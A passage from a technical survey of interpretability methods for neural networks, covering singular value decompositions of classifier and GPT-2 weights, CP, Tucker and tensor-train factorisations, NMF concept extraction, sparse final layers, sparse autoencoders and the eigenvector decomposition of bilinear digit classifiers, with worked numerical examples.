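Praggastis and colleagues did this for convolutional image classifiers, which slide small filters across an image. A convolutional layer's weights have four indices (output channel, input channel, height and width), so the layer's SVD depends on how the weights are arranged into a matrix. They flattened each filter into one row. In the first layer of VGG-16, a large classifier of photographs, a filter covers a 3 by 3 patch in three colours, so each row has 27 numbers and the matrix has 27 singular values. If the same layer is written as a matrix acting on the whole image, it has about 151,000 singular values.

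They preferred the small matrix because it applies to every patch of the image in the same way. They also found that a score computed from its singular values correlated closely with test accuracy within three families of networks ($r^2$ between 0.81 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.12 for the huge matrix). This supports their choice of matrix, but has little bearing on whether anyone can interpret the singular vectors.

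They interpreted a vector by generating an image that produces a strong response along it and looking for real images that do the same. One of their networks classified MNIST digits with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. In its second convolutional layer, six singular vectors responded strongly to most images of every digit, and others responded to the background or the dark area just left of a stroke. In the next layer, the generated images for the two largest singular values contained an S-curve and a figure eight. In VGG-16, trained on ImageNet photographs, they found a direction that two pictures of dogs had in common.

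These observations are suggestive, but Praggastis and colleagues didn't remove any direction to see whether the classifier's predictions changed. Brown, a co-author, later commented that singular directions were sometimes more interpretable than neurons, but that the top direction was systematically less so. In VGG-16 it often corresponded to a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share.

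Also in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black studied the GPT-2 family of language models. Each layer in these models adds its output to a running vector, and a final matrix converts that vector into a score for every token (a word or word fragment). Millidge and Black took singular vectors of the layers' weight matrices, multiplied them by the final matrix, and read the tokens with the highest scores.

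Many of these lists had a clear theme. One attention head in GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Random matrices produced no clear themes. The two researchers then spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, and counted a direction as readable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens belonged together. Later layers had more readable directions. The top direction was usually unreadable, and its top tokens were often the most common or least common ones.

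Millidge and Black also asked GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of each matrix. It rated about 70 to 80% of them as readable. However, its ratings did not reproduce the dip at the top direction, and Millidge and Black thought it was biased towards finding a theme. The hand labels are therefore better evidence about the top direction, even though they depend on two people's judgement.

In a small removal test, subtracting the "fire" component made the model less likely to output "fire" after a prompt where that word was expected. Subtracting other components had less effect. However, removing one component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other layers performed similar functions.

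The ten-template example probably explains why the top direction was so often hard to interpret. Each output that shares a pattern adds to the same singular value, so widely shared patterns come first. Fur is useful for many animal classes, and common words are likely in almost any sentence, so these patterns do little to separate one class or sentence from another.

Later studies tried to make the method more systematic. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists several studies of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, including one that traced communication between attention heads through a few singular directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) adds the biases to the weight matrices so that the same decomposition works for attention and MLP layers. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses pairs of singular vectors to describe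 what each attention head in CLIP, a model of images and text, reads and writes, without running the model on any data. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) does something similar for the MLP layers of GPT-2. It also measures how much each pair contributes to a prediction, which neither of the 2022 studies did systematically.

Other results cast doubt on using the singular value as a measure of importance. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the weights of three language models with random matrices, treating departures from randomness as signs of learning. It found departures among the largest singular values, as expected, and also among the smallest, which truncation would drop first. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped with the main directions in the models' activations.

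In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured the share of a layer's actual output that lies along a component's output direction, minus the share along a random direction, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, components from the ordinary SVD scored 0.015 on average. Applying the SVD separately to blocks of the matrix's columns raised the average to 0.122, but in the last layer both methods scored 0.013.

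The large gap in most layers suggests that the SVD of a whole matrix can miss much of what the layer does on real text. Manvi and Tajreen also report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but this is weaker evidence because their program tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best one that passed. They don't claim that a person can understand the components.

### CP, Tucker and tensor-train forms

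Flattening a convolutional layer's weights into a matrix combines the input channel, height and width into a single index. Tensor factorisations keep these indices separate. For example, a kernel $K$ with 64 output channels, 64 input channels and 3 by 3 patches has 36,864 weights. Let $a$ and $b$ index the output and input channels, and $x$ and $y$ the vertical and horizontal positions.

The CP form is a sum of $R$ outer products:

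$$K_{abxy}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}p_{ar}\,q_{br}\,s_{xr}\,t_{yr}$$

Each component has one pattern over output channels, one over input channels, one vertical profile and one horizontal profile. This takes $64+64+3+3=134$ numbers, so a rank-32 form has 4,288, about a ninth of the original. Engineers use this form to speed up networks because the layer can run as four thin convolutions in a row.

The Tucker form allows every pattern for one index to combine with every pattern for the others:

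$$K_{abxy}\approx\sum_{i,j,k,l}G_{ijkl}\,P_{ai}\,Q_{bj}\,S_{xk}\,T_{yl}$$

The array $G$, called the core, holds the strength of each combination. With ranks $R_1$ to $R_4$, the form has $R_1R_2R_3R_4+64R_1+64R_2+3R_3+3R_4$ numbers. CP is the special case in which $G$ is zero except where all four indices are equal.

A tensor train arranges small tensors in a line and connects each to the next by a shared index:

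$$K_{abxy}\approx\sum_{i,j,k}P_{ai}\,S_{ixj}\,T_{jyk}\,Q_{kb}$$

The bond dimension of a shared index is the number of values it can take. If the three bond dimensions are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the form has $64r_1+3r_1r_2+3r_2r_3+64r_3$ numbers. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, describe how to compute such a form by repeated SVDs. The first SVD splits off one tensor, the next splits the remainder, and so on.

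| Form of the 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Original | 36,864 |
| SVD of the flattened 64 × 576 matrix, rank 6 | 3,840 |
| CP, rank 32 | 4,288 |
| Tucker, core 16 × 16 × 3 × 3 | 4,370 |
| Tensor train, all bond dimensions 18 | 4,248 |

These sizes don't measure accuracy. A kernel filled with random numbers would need at least 282 CP components to match it exactly, and those would take more space than the kernel itself. Compression only works if training produces weights that are close to low rank, or if the designer builds in the low-rank form from the start.

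The order of the indices also matters for a tensor train. The tensor train in the table has the spatial indices in the middle. Putting the two channel indices first limits the bond dimensions to only 8, 7 and 3 for about the same number of weights.

### When tensor components are unique

CP components are usually unique, as noted earlier, and they don't need to be perpendicular. Kruskal gave the best-known condition in 1977. Put the patterns for one index side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, and let $k_A$ be the largest number such that every set of $k_A$ columns is linearly independent. Define $k_B$ and $k_C$ in the same way for the other two indices of a third-order tensor. If

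$$k_A+k_B+k_C\ge 2R+2$$

then the $R$ components are unique, apart from their order and from rescaling the patterns within each component. For a tensor with $N$ indices, the right-hand side becomes $2R+N-1$.

The rank-32 kernel typically meets this condition. Its channel patterns have length 64, so all 32 of them are normally independent, while at most three of its spatial profiles, which have length 3, can be. The total is $32+32+3+3=70$, and the condition requires 67. A matrix can't meet the condition, because $N$ is 2 and the required total is $2R+1$, but the two numbers on the left add up to at most $2R$.

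The Tucker factors, like those of a two-factor form, are not unique, because multiplying the matrix $P$ by any invertible matrix and the core by its inverse leaves the kernel unchanged. The same is true of $Q$, $S$ and $T$. The higher-order SVD, which researchers have also applied to an MNIST classifier's tensor, removes most of this freedom by requiring the patterns to be perpendicular and the core to satisfy a condition. The question of whether perpendicular patterns are meaningful therefore applies here too.

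Uniqueness in CP has a catch, since Kruskal's condition concerns exact decompositions and trained weights are at best close to low rank. The result of Eckart and Young has no counterpart for CP, and a best rank-$R$ approximation may not even exist. For two independent vectors $p$ and $q$, the tensor

$$p\otimes p\otimes q+p\otimes q\otimes p+q\otimes p\otimes p$$

has rank 3. (The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the outer product.) But the difference between $n$ times the triple outer product of $p+q/n$ and $n$ times the triple outer product of $p$ comes as close to it as one likes as $n$ grows. The two components grow without limit and nearly cancel. Someone who looked at either one alone would get a badly wrong idea of the tensor.

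### Does compression make a classifier easier to interpret?

A compressed classifier has fewer parameters, but it isn't necessarily easier to understand. Hamreras and colleagues note that convolutional layers in CP or Tucker form often perform well at fairly low ranks, which is a finding about accuracy and size rather than interpretability. In a CP component of the kernel above, the 3 by 3 spatial part is easy to picture. The two channel patterns are lists of 64 numbers, and understanding them requires knowing what each channel does.

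Calvi, Moniri and colleagues (2019), in *Compression and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Tucker Tensor Layer*, claimed both benefits for an MNIST classifier. Its hidden layer has 300 ReLU neurons, and they treated the layer's weights as a 28 by 28 by 300 tensor. They trained the layer in Tucker form from the start, so there was no original classifier for it to match. The results were:

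| Core of the hidden layer | Numbers in the layer | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 235,200 | 1 | 95.9% |
| 10 × 10 × 30 | 12,560 | 18.73-fold | 95.6% |
| 5 × 5 × 10 | 3,530 | 66.63-fold | 93.3% |

The 18.73-fold compression reduces accuracy very little, while the 66.63-fold compression raises the error rate from 4.1% to 6.7%. The 66.63-fold figure covers only the hidden layer. If the 3,000 weights of an ordinary output layer are included, the whole network shrinks about 36-fold. Even uncompressed, the network is less accurate than a smaller ReLU network that reached about 97% in the Fashion-MNIST benchmark.

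Calvi and colleagues use "interpretability" narrowly, to mean identifying which axis of the image matters more. During training, they compared the sizes of the gradients for the vertical and horizontal patterns. This comparison doesn't explain how the network recognises a particular digit. The method worked on artificial images made of black rows or black columns. On MNIST, it found no difference between the axes. On Fashion-MNIST, they conclude that the horizontal axis matters more, although the inequality they print points the other way.

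The compressed layer can be inspected visually, though they didn't pursue this. With the smallest core, the weights of all 300 neurons are combinations of just ten images, which are easy to display. However, any invertible mixture of the ten would represent the weights equally well, and the ReLUs again make it hard to trace how any one image affects the predicted digit.

*Interaction decompositions for tensor network regression* (Convy and Whaley, 2022) studies classifiers without ReLUs, whose outputs are exact polynomials in the pixels. It uses MNIST images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Each class score is a weighted sum of every possible product of different pixels, from single pixels to all 64 multiplied together. There are $2^{64}$ such products, too many to store a weight for each, so a network of small tensors generates the weights. The network has 51,200 parameters when the tensors are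 arranged in a ring and 250,560 when they are arranged in a tree.

Convy and Whaley split each trained classifier exactly by degree, the number of pixels multiplied together. They then measured its accuracy using only the terms up to a given degree. For comparison, they trained new classifiers that had only those terms:

| Highest degree used | Ring, truncated | Ring, newly trained | Tree, truncated | Tree, newly trained |
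|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 84.6% | 21.7% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 46% | 96.2% | 42% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 98.0% | 61% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 88% | 98.3% | 74% | 98.5% |
| 64 (all terms) | 98.3% | – | 98.5% | – |

A newly trained quadratic classifier with a free weight for every pair of pixels reached 96.5% accuracy, so pairs are enough to classify most of these small digits. This is encouraging for bilinear classifiers, which use only pairs. But the full classifiers work differently, so a simple classifier that does the same task well is a poor guide to how they do it. The ring needs terms up to about degree 31 before its accuracy levels off, and most degrees are close to chance on their own.

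The split by degree is exact, but it can be hard to use. In the Fashion-MNIST classifiers, the contributions of some degrees had magnitudes between 100 and 10,000, and terms of different degrees almost cancelled to give final scores that were supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The split also depends on the pixel scale. Convy and Whaley set black to −0.5 and white to 0.5. Setting black to 0 instead, and adjusting the weights to keep the outputs the same, would move weight between degrees, because $(x_1+0.5)(x_2+0.5)$ contains terms of degree 0, 1 and 2.

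Hamreras and colleagues make the broadest case for interpreting tensorised networks, which store their weights as tensor trains or similar forms. Each shared index in a tensor train carries a list of numbers from one small tensor to the next, and they suggest reading these lists as intermediate steps within a layer. They also propose using tensor trains inside sparse autoencoders. They don't test these proposals with experiments, and all three are affiliated with Multiverse Computing, a company that works on this kind of compression.

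Hamreras and colleagues acknowledge that one can insert a matrix and its inverse at any shared index without changing the layer, and they see the resulting versions as different views of the same computation. Two-factor forms have the same freedom, which means that a single number on a shared index has no fixed meaning. Some quantities stay the same, such as the singular values found when cutting the train at that index, and they suggest using these to measure how correlations are organised in the weights.

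Even those quantities depend on how one turns the weight matrix into a tensor. A convolutional kernel already has four indices, and 784 pixels form a natural 28 by 28 grid. Hidden neurons have no natural order, so splitting 300 of them into a 15 by 20 grid is arbitrary. The 4 by 4 identity matrix shows how much the order can matter. Splitting its row number and its column number into two binary indices each gives a tensor train with a bond dimension of 1, the smallest possible. Swapping the matrix's second and third rows raises the bond dimension to 4, the largest possible. In a network, that swap would only renumber two neurons, and every output would stay the same if the next layer's weights were renumbered to match.

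## Factorised activations and sparse final layers

Some methods leave all or nearly all of a classifier's weights unchanged. They either factorise its activations on a set of images or refit the final layer so that each class depends on only a few neurons. Both approaches work on large ReLU networks, and nearly all the results below come from classifiers of photographs, not digits.

### Non-negative factors

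Let $H$ be the activation matrix of one layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller matrices, neither with any negative entries, whose product is close to $H$:

$$\min_{S\ge 0,\;P\ge 0}\ \|H-SP\|^2$$

Each row of $P$ is a pattern of activation across the neurons, and each row of $S$ lists how much of each pattern one image contains. ReLU activations are never negative, so NMF applies to them directly.

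The SVD would reach a smaller error with the same number of components, but it can represent an inactive neuron with positive and negative contributions that cancel. In NMF, contributions can't be negative, so the product is zero for that neuron only if every pattern present in the image is zero there. ReLU layers produce many zeros, which pushes the patterns towards covering separate groups of neurons.

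For example, suppose two neurons respond to a loop and two others to a vertical stem. A 0 gives the activations $(1,1,0,0)$, a 1 gives $(0,0,1,1)$ and a 9 gives $(1,1,1,1)$. Up to scale, the SVD's patterns are $(1,1,1,1)$, which is loop plus stem, and $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which is loop minus stem. NMF with two components has only one exact solution, apart from order and scale, and its patterns are the loop $(1,1,0,0)$ and the stem $(0,0,1,1)$.

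NMF finds these parts because some images contain one without the other. If all the images were 9s, one pattern, $(1,1,1,1)$, would be enough. If the images gave $(2,2,1,1)$ and $(1,1,2,2)$, those two rows would be non-negative patterns that fit the data exactly, just as the loop and the stem would. Finding the best solution is computationally hard in general. The usual algorithms improve $S$ and $P$ in turn, and can stop at different solutions from different starting points.

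*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that two older methods minimise the same error under other constraints. Clustering replaces each row of $H$ with the centre of its nearest cluster, so an image can contain only one component. Principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD of the activations after subtracting their average, requires perpendicular patterns. PCA can miss something that every image shares. If all the dog pictures show a head, the head adds little to the variance, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

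### From one image to its logits

Papers in this field call the components concepts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, showed how to compute an image's concepts and then compute its logits from those concepts. One of their classifiers was ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 activations at each position. They collected these grids for the training images of one class, treated every position as a row of $H$, and factorised $H$ into, say, ten components.

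A new image gives 49 new rows. Keeping the patterns $P$ fixed, one finds the non-negative scores that best reproduce these rows. The 49 scores for one component form a small map of where it occurs, and enlarging this map to the size of the photograph might highlight a dog's muzzle. To show what the component represents, Zhang and colleagues displayed the training images in which it scored highest, with the matching regions highlighted.

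ResNet-50 then averages the 49 rows and applies a linear final layer. The logit of class $k$ is therefore

$$z_k=\sum_j \bar s_j\,(p_j\cdot w_k)+\bar r\cdot w_k+b_k$$

Here $\bar s_j$ is the average score of component $j$, $p_j$ is its pattern, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias of class $k$, and $\bar r$ is the average of what the factorisation does not reproduce. Suppose three components have average scores of 2, 0.5 and 1, and their patterns have dot products of 3, 4 and −1 with the class weights. They contribute 6, 2 and −1 to the logit. If $\bar r$ contributes 0.6 and the bias is −0.1, the logit is 7.5.

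The sum is exact only if it includes the leftover part, which nobody can interpret. Without that part, the classifier is approximate and gives a logit of 6.9 in the example. The explanation also starts at the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't cover how the network computes "muzzle" from pixels.

### Fidelity and tests with people

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by how often the approximate classifier chose the same class as the original, and by the relative error in the logits. PCA did best, NMF came close, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more components, replacing the original classifier with the approximate one lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF. That test was fairly easy because it considered only five candidate classes.

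They also recruited 157 people online and showed each of them images with one component highlighted. The participants had to pick the matching component from five sets of example pictures, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table combines their results with measurements by Fel, Boutin and colleagues on the layer before ResNet-50's final one:

| | PCA | NMF | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
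| Relative error in activations | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of scores that are zero | 0% | 44% | 95% |
| Change between subsets of the images (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| People correct, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 37.8% | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| People correct, Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 40.0% | 62.6% | 44.8% |
| People correct, ResNet-50 on birds | 57.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |

NMF loses little fidelity compared with PCA, and its components are much easier to recognise. Its advantage over clustering is less certain, since the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the PCA group was as confident as the NMF group (both 78%) but got half as many answers right.

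*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could tell what a classifier would do, not just recognise its components. The method applies NMF to the activations of random image crops. If a component looks like a mixture, the method factorises an earlier layer on the crops where that component is strongest. It ranks components by randomly weakening them and measuring how much of the variation in the logit each one accounts for, alone or in combination with others. In one example, ResNet-50 had labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential components looked like dirt and ski pants.

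Participants saw a few images with the classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers on new images. Averaged over three sessions, their accuracy was:

| Task | No explanation | *CRAFT* |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 94% |
| Leaves | 75% | 86% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 52% |

The gain is very large for huskies and wolves, a task designed around a biased classifier. On the foxes, chosen as a hard case of classifier error, none of the explanation methods tested did better than no explanation. The groups were small (22 to 32 people for *CRAFT*), but the result suggests that readable components help most when the classifier relies on something simple, such as the background.

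### Refitting only the final layer

NMF replaces neurons with patterns. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the neurons and reduced how many of them each class uses. ResNet-50's final layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes has about two million weights. They froze all the earlier layers and refitted this one with a penalty known as the elastic net. For a single numerical output, it solves

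$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta+\beta_0-y\|^2+\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

where $X$ holds the rescaled activations for $N$ images, $y$ the target, and $\beta$ the new weights. For classification, a loss suited to classes replaces the squared error. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ divides it between the sum of absolute weights and the sum of squares.

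The absolute values produce exact zeros. With a single neuron whose correlation with the target is $c$, the best weight has the sign of $c$ and the size

$$|\beta|=\frac{\max(|c|-\lambda\alpha,\,0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$, a correlation of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.3, while a correlation of 0.15 gives zero. The squared part shrinks weights without setting them to zero. It also makes strongly correlated neurons enter the model together, so the fit doesn't pick one of them arbitrarily.

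Wong and colleagues computed a path of final layers. They began with a $\lambda$ just large enough to make every weight zero, then lowered it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous one. As $\lambda$ falls, neurons gain nonzero weights one after another until the layer is dense. From each path they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, the chosen layer used about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 neurons for each class.

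They then tested each layer using only the ten neurons with the largest weights, and again using only the others:

| Final layer | All neurons | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten types of place, dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten types of place, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

On ImageNet, sparsity lowered accuracy by under two percentage points, and the ten largest weights accounted for most of what the sparse layer did, but not for most of what the dense layer did. In the dense layer of the places classifier, the top ten neurons were sufficient, but so were all the others without them, so listing only those ten would wrongly suggest that the classifier needs them. Sparsity also lowered accuracy more on places, by about six points.

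In the main experiment with people, participants saw pictures of five neurons that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. They then chose which of three photographs the classifier would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, where chance was 33.3%. Part of the difference comes from showing only five neurons, which are a fair sample of 25 but reveal little about a layer that uses 2,048. This is also a practical reason to use a sparse layer, since looking at a few neurons tells people more about it.

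The sparse layer also made errors easier to trace. Setting a single neuron to zero corrected over 30% of the layer's mistakes. When participants saw a picture of what activates the neuron most strongly associated with the wrong answer, they found that pattern in 71% of the misclassified photographs, compared with 17% for a random neuron.

However, a refitted layer is a new classifier, and similar accuracy doesn't show that it works the same way as the old one. The best evidence that findings about the new layer apply to the original comes from a classifier of abusive comments. Judging by its neurons, the sparse version treated religious words as evidence against abuse. Adding "christianity" to abusive comments changed the sparse version's answer in 74.4% of cases and the original's in 62.2%. In a test on film reviews, replacing a word based on one neuron's associations reversed the sparse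 classifier's answer 73% of the time and the original's only 52%. The sparse layer is therefore a useful source of guesses about the original, but each guess needs checking.

### Larger dictionaries

NMF as described uses far fewer components than neurons. Dictionary learning often uses more components than neurons, but allows only a few for each input. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few at a time.

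A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary with a small auxiliary network. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into scores, and its decoder adds up the dictionary's directions $d_j$ in proportion to them:

$$s=f(Eh+e),\qquad \hat h=\sum_j s_j d_j+d_0$$

Here $E$ is a weight matrix, $e$ and $d_0$ are biases, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the scores, which drives most of them to zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest scores instead. The result has sparse use, as defined earlier, though its directions can be dense. Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to approximate the features of this kind of autoencoder in a language model.

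Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations well, but can give different dictionaries each time. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained several types on DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and changed only the random starting point. They paired up the directions from different runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Method | Variance of activations explained | Stability |
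|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Convex NMF is a variant of NMF that also works on activations with negative values. Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret a similarity near 0.5 as meaning that about half the components reappear in a new run, but the average could also be near 0.5 if every component changed somewhat.

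Their archetypal autoencoder restricts each direction to a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres, which stand in for real activations. The relaxed version, which allows a small departure from this average, matches TopK on fidelity and convex NMF on stability. Some of the stability may come from the initialisation, because their printed code starts each direction at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting point.

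They also compared the dictionaries with classifiers' final-layer weights. For each class, they found the dictionary direction closest to the class weights and measured the similarity between them, where 1 means identical. With the largest dictionaries, average similarity was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed version on ResNet-50, and 0.17 and 0.56 on ConvNeXt. With small dictionaries, some archetypal versions did worse than TopK on ConvNeXt. So besides making runs agree, the restriction can bring dictionaries closer to the classifier's own directions, though the match is still only partial. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes another fault, the splitting of one visual concept into several, to the assumption that components occur independently.

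### Describing the data or the classifier

The main objection to all these factorisations is that they may describe the images more than the classifier. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find structure that the network never uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four components will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one is active at a time. Separate components for colour and shape would describe the computation better, but two would be active for every object.

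An MNIST perceptron with 100 hidden neurons and ten logits has the same problem in a simple form. Its final weight matrix has rank at most ten, so the activations can vary in at least 90 dimensions without changing any logit. NMF minimises the error in all 100 dimensions alike. The result also depends on the choice of images, as the loops and stems showed. Archetypal autoencoders, which tie each direction to the data, do not remove this dependence. In the discussion of their essay, one of the authors agreed that the argument is not conclusive.

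One reply is to change the components and see whether the classifier's output changes. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues used 100,000 images and removed components in order of estimated importance. The logit fell faster than with an older ranking based on gradients, which shows that the components affect the output. But their ranking also did better when the components came from PCA and other factorisations, so the test is better evidence about the ranking than about whether NMF found the right parts. The test is even weaker when the components feed into a linear final layer, because the effect of every removal can be calculated exactly from the formula for $z_k$.

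*CRAFT* also tests its method on a ResNet-50 with random weights. For the class "chain saw", the components mostly reflected colours and looked nothing like those of the trained network. This is good evidence that the components don't come from the images alone, although it rests on looking at a few pictures.

Results from language models cast more doubt on causal tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed part of an autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random versions scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.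 *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar failure for automatic ratings of how interpretable components are. These numbers may not hold for image classifiers, but success on a causal test there is weak evidence without a random baseline.

Another reply is to change the factorisation's objective. *FACE* (2025) points out that NMF's reconstructed activations can change the final layers' prediction, and adds a penalty for this. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) starts from the similarity between images and verbal descriptions, then fits the components to the classifier's activations. Across 50 images, the fitted scores followed the activations more than the descriptions.

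Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information from several layers, or decomposing the weights, which determine what the network computes. *FaCT* (2025) builds the network so that pixel contributions add up exactly to each component, and component contributions add up exactly to each logit. But like bilinear classifiers, it requires training a special architecture from the start.

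## How a bilinear classifier splits exactly into eigenvectors

A bilinear layer applies two weight matrices to its input $x$ and multiplies the results element by element:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Many current language models use a similar layer, but with a nonlinear function on one of the two maps. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed leaving that function out to make networks easier to analyse. Pearce and colleagues developed the proposal into a method for interpreting classifiers. They also tested the change in a small language model, where the bilinear version matched the popular SwiGLU design for equal training time, but SwiGLU needed about 6% less data to reach the same loss.

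In Sharkey's comparison, a ReLU neuron multiplies its weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise, while a bilinear neuron multiplies one weighted sum by another. A bilinear neuron's response to a mixture of patterns, unlike a ReLU neuron's, therefore splits into terms for pairs of patterns. If the input is $d_1+d_2$, the bilinear neuron's output is a sum of four products: each pattern with itself, and the two patterns with each other in both orders.

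### One matrix for each digit

The digit classifiers have three parts. An embedding matrix turns the 784 pixels into a shorter list $x$ (300 numbers in the standard model of the 2024 workshop paper), the bilinear layer computes its products, and an output matrix $P$ combines these into ten logits.

If $W_a$ and $V_a$ are the rows of the two weight matrices that belong to hidden neuron $a$, the neuron's output is

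$$(W_a\cdot x)(V_a\cdot x)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ai}V_{aj}\,x_ix_j$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Its weights make up the neuron's interaction matrix, $W_aV_a^\top$. Stacking these matrices for all neurons gives a third-order tensor with entries $B_{aij}=W_{ai}V_{aj}$.

The row of $P$ for digit $k$ lists how much each neuron adds to that digit's logit. Contracting the tensor with this row means multiplying each neuron's matrix by its number in the row and adding up the results:

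$$Q_k=\sum_a P_{ka}\,W_aV_a^\top,\qquad z_k=x^\top Q_k\,x$$

One matrix now describes everything the layer does for digit $k$. The same step works for any other output direction, such as the difference between two digits' rows.

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. One neuron computes $x_1(x_1+2x_2)$ and has output weight 2, and the other computes $x_2^2$ and has output weight −1. Then

$$Q=2\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

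and the logit is $2x_1^2+4x_1x_2-x_2^2$.

### From the matrix to squared overlaps

The symmetrisation used earlier to compare two layers also simplifies $Q$. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q+Q^\top)$, and an antisymmetric part $A$, for which $A^\top=-A$. The antisymmetric part never affects the logit. Since $x^\top Ax$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose:

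$$x^\top Ax=x^\top A^\top x=-x^\top Ax$$

Only zero equals its own negative. Symmetrisation therefore discards $A$ and changes no output, and *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* points out that it can wait until after training. With 300 inputs, it reduces the 90,000 entries of $Q_k$ to 45,150 independent numbers. In the small example it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

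An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, $Qv=\lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the stretching factor. According to the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix of real numbers has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, with real eigenvalues. The matrix is then a sum of one term per eigenvector, and multiplying by $x$ on both sides gives the logit:

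$$Q_k=\sum_i\lambda_i\,v_iv_i^\top,\qquad z_k=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The matrix in the example has eigenvalue 3 with eigenvector $(2,1)/\sqrt5$, and eigenvalue −2 with eigenvector $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$. The logit is therefore

$$\tfrac35(2x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac25(x_1-2x_2)^2$$

For the input $(1,1)$ this is $5.4-0.4=5$. The neurons give the same answer, $2\times3-1=5$.

No term multiplies the overlap with one eigenvector by the overlap with another, so each eigenvector's contribution to the logit can be interpreted separately. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so keeping the eigenvectors with the largest $|\lambda_i|$ gives the best low-rank approximation of $Q_k$, by the Eckart–Young theorem. The terms of an SVD of the matrix before symmetrisation would also add up to the right logit, but they would generally be products of overlaps with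 two different patterns, and they would change with the antisymmetric part, which has no effect on the logit.

### How an AND rule becomes two opposed components

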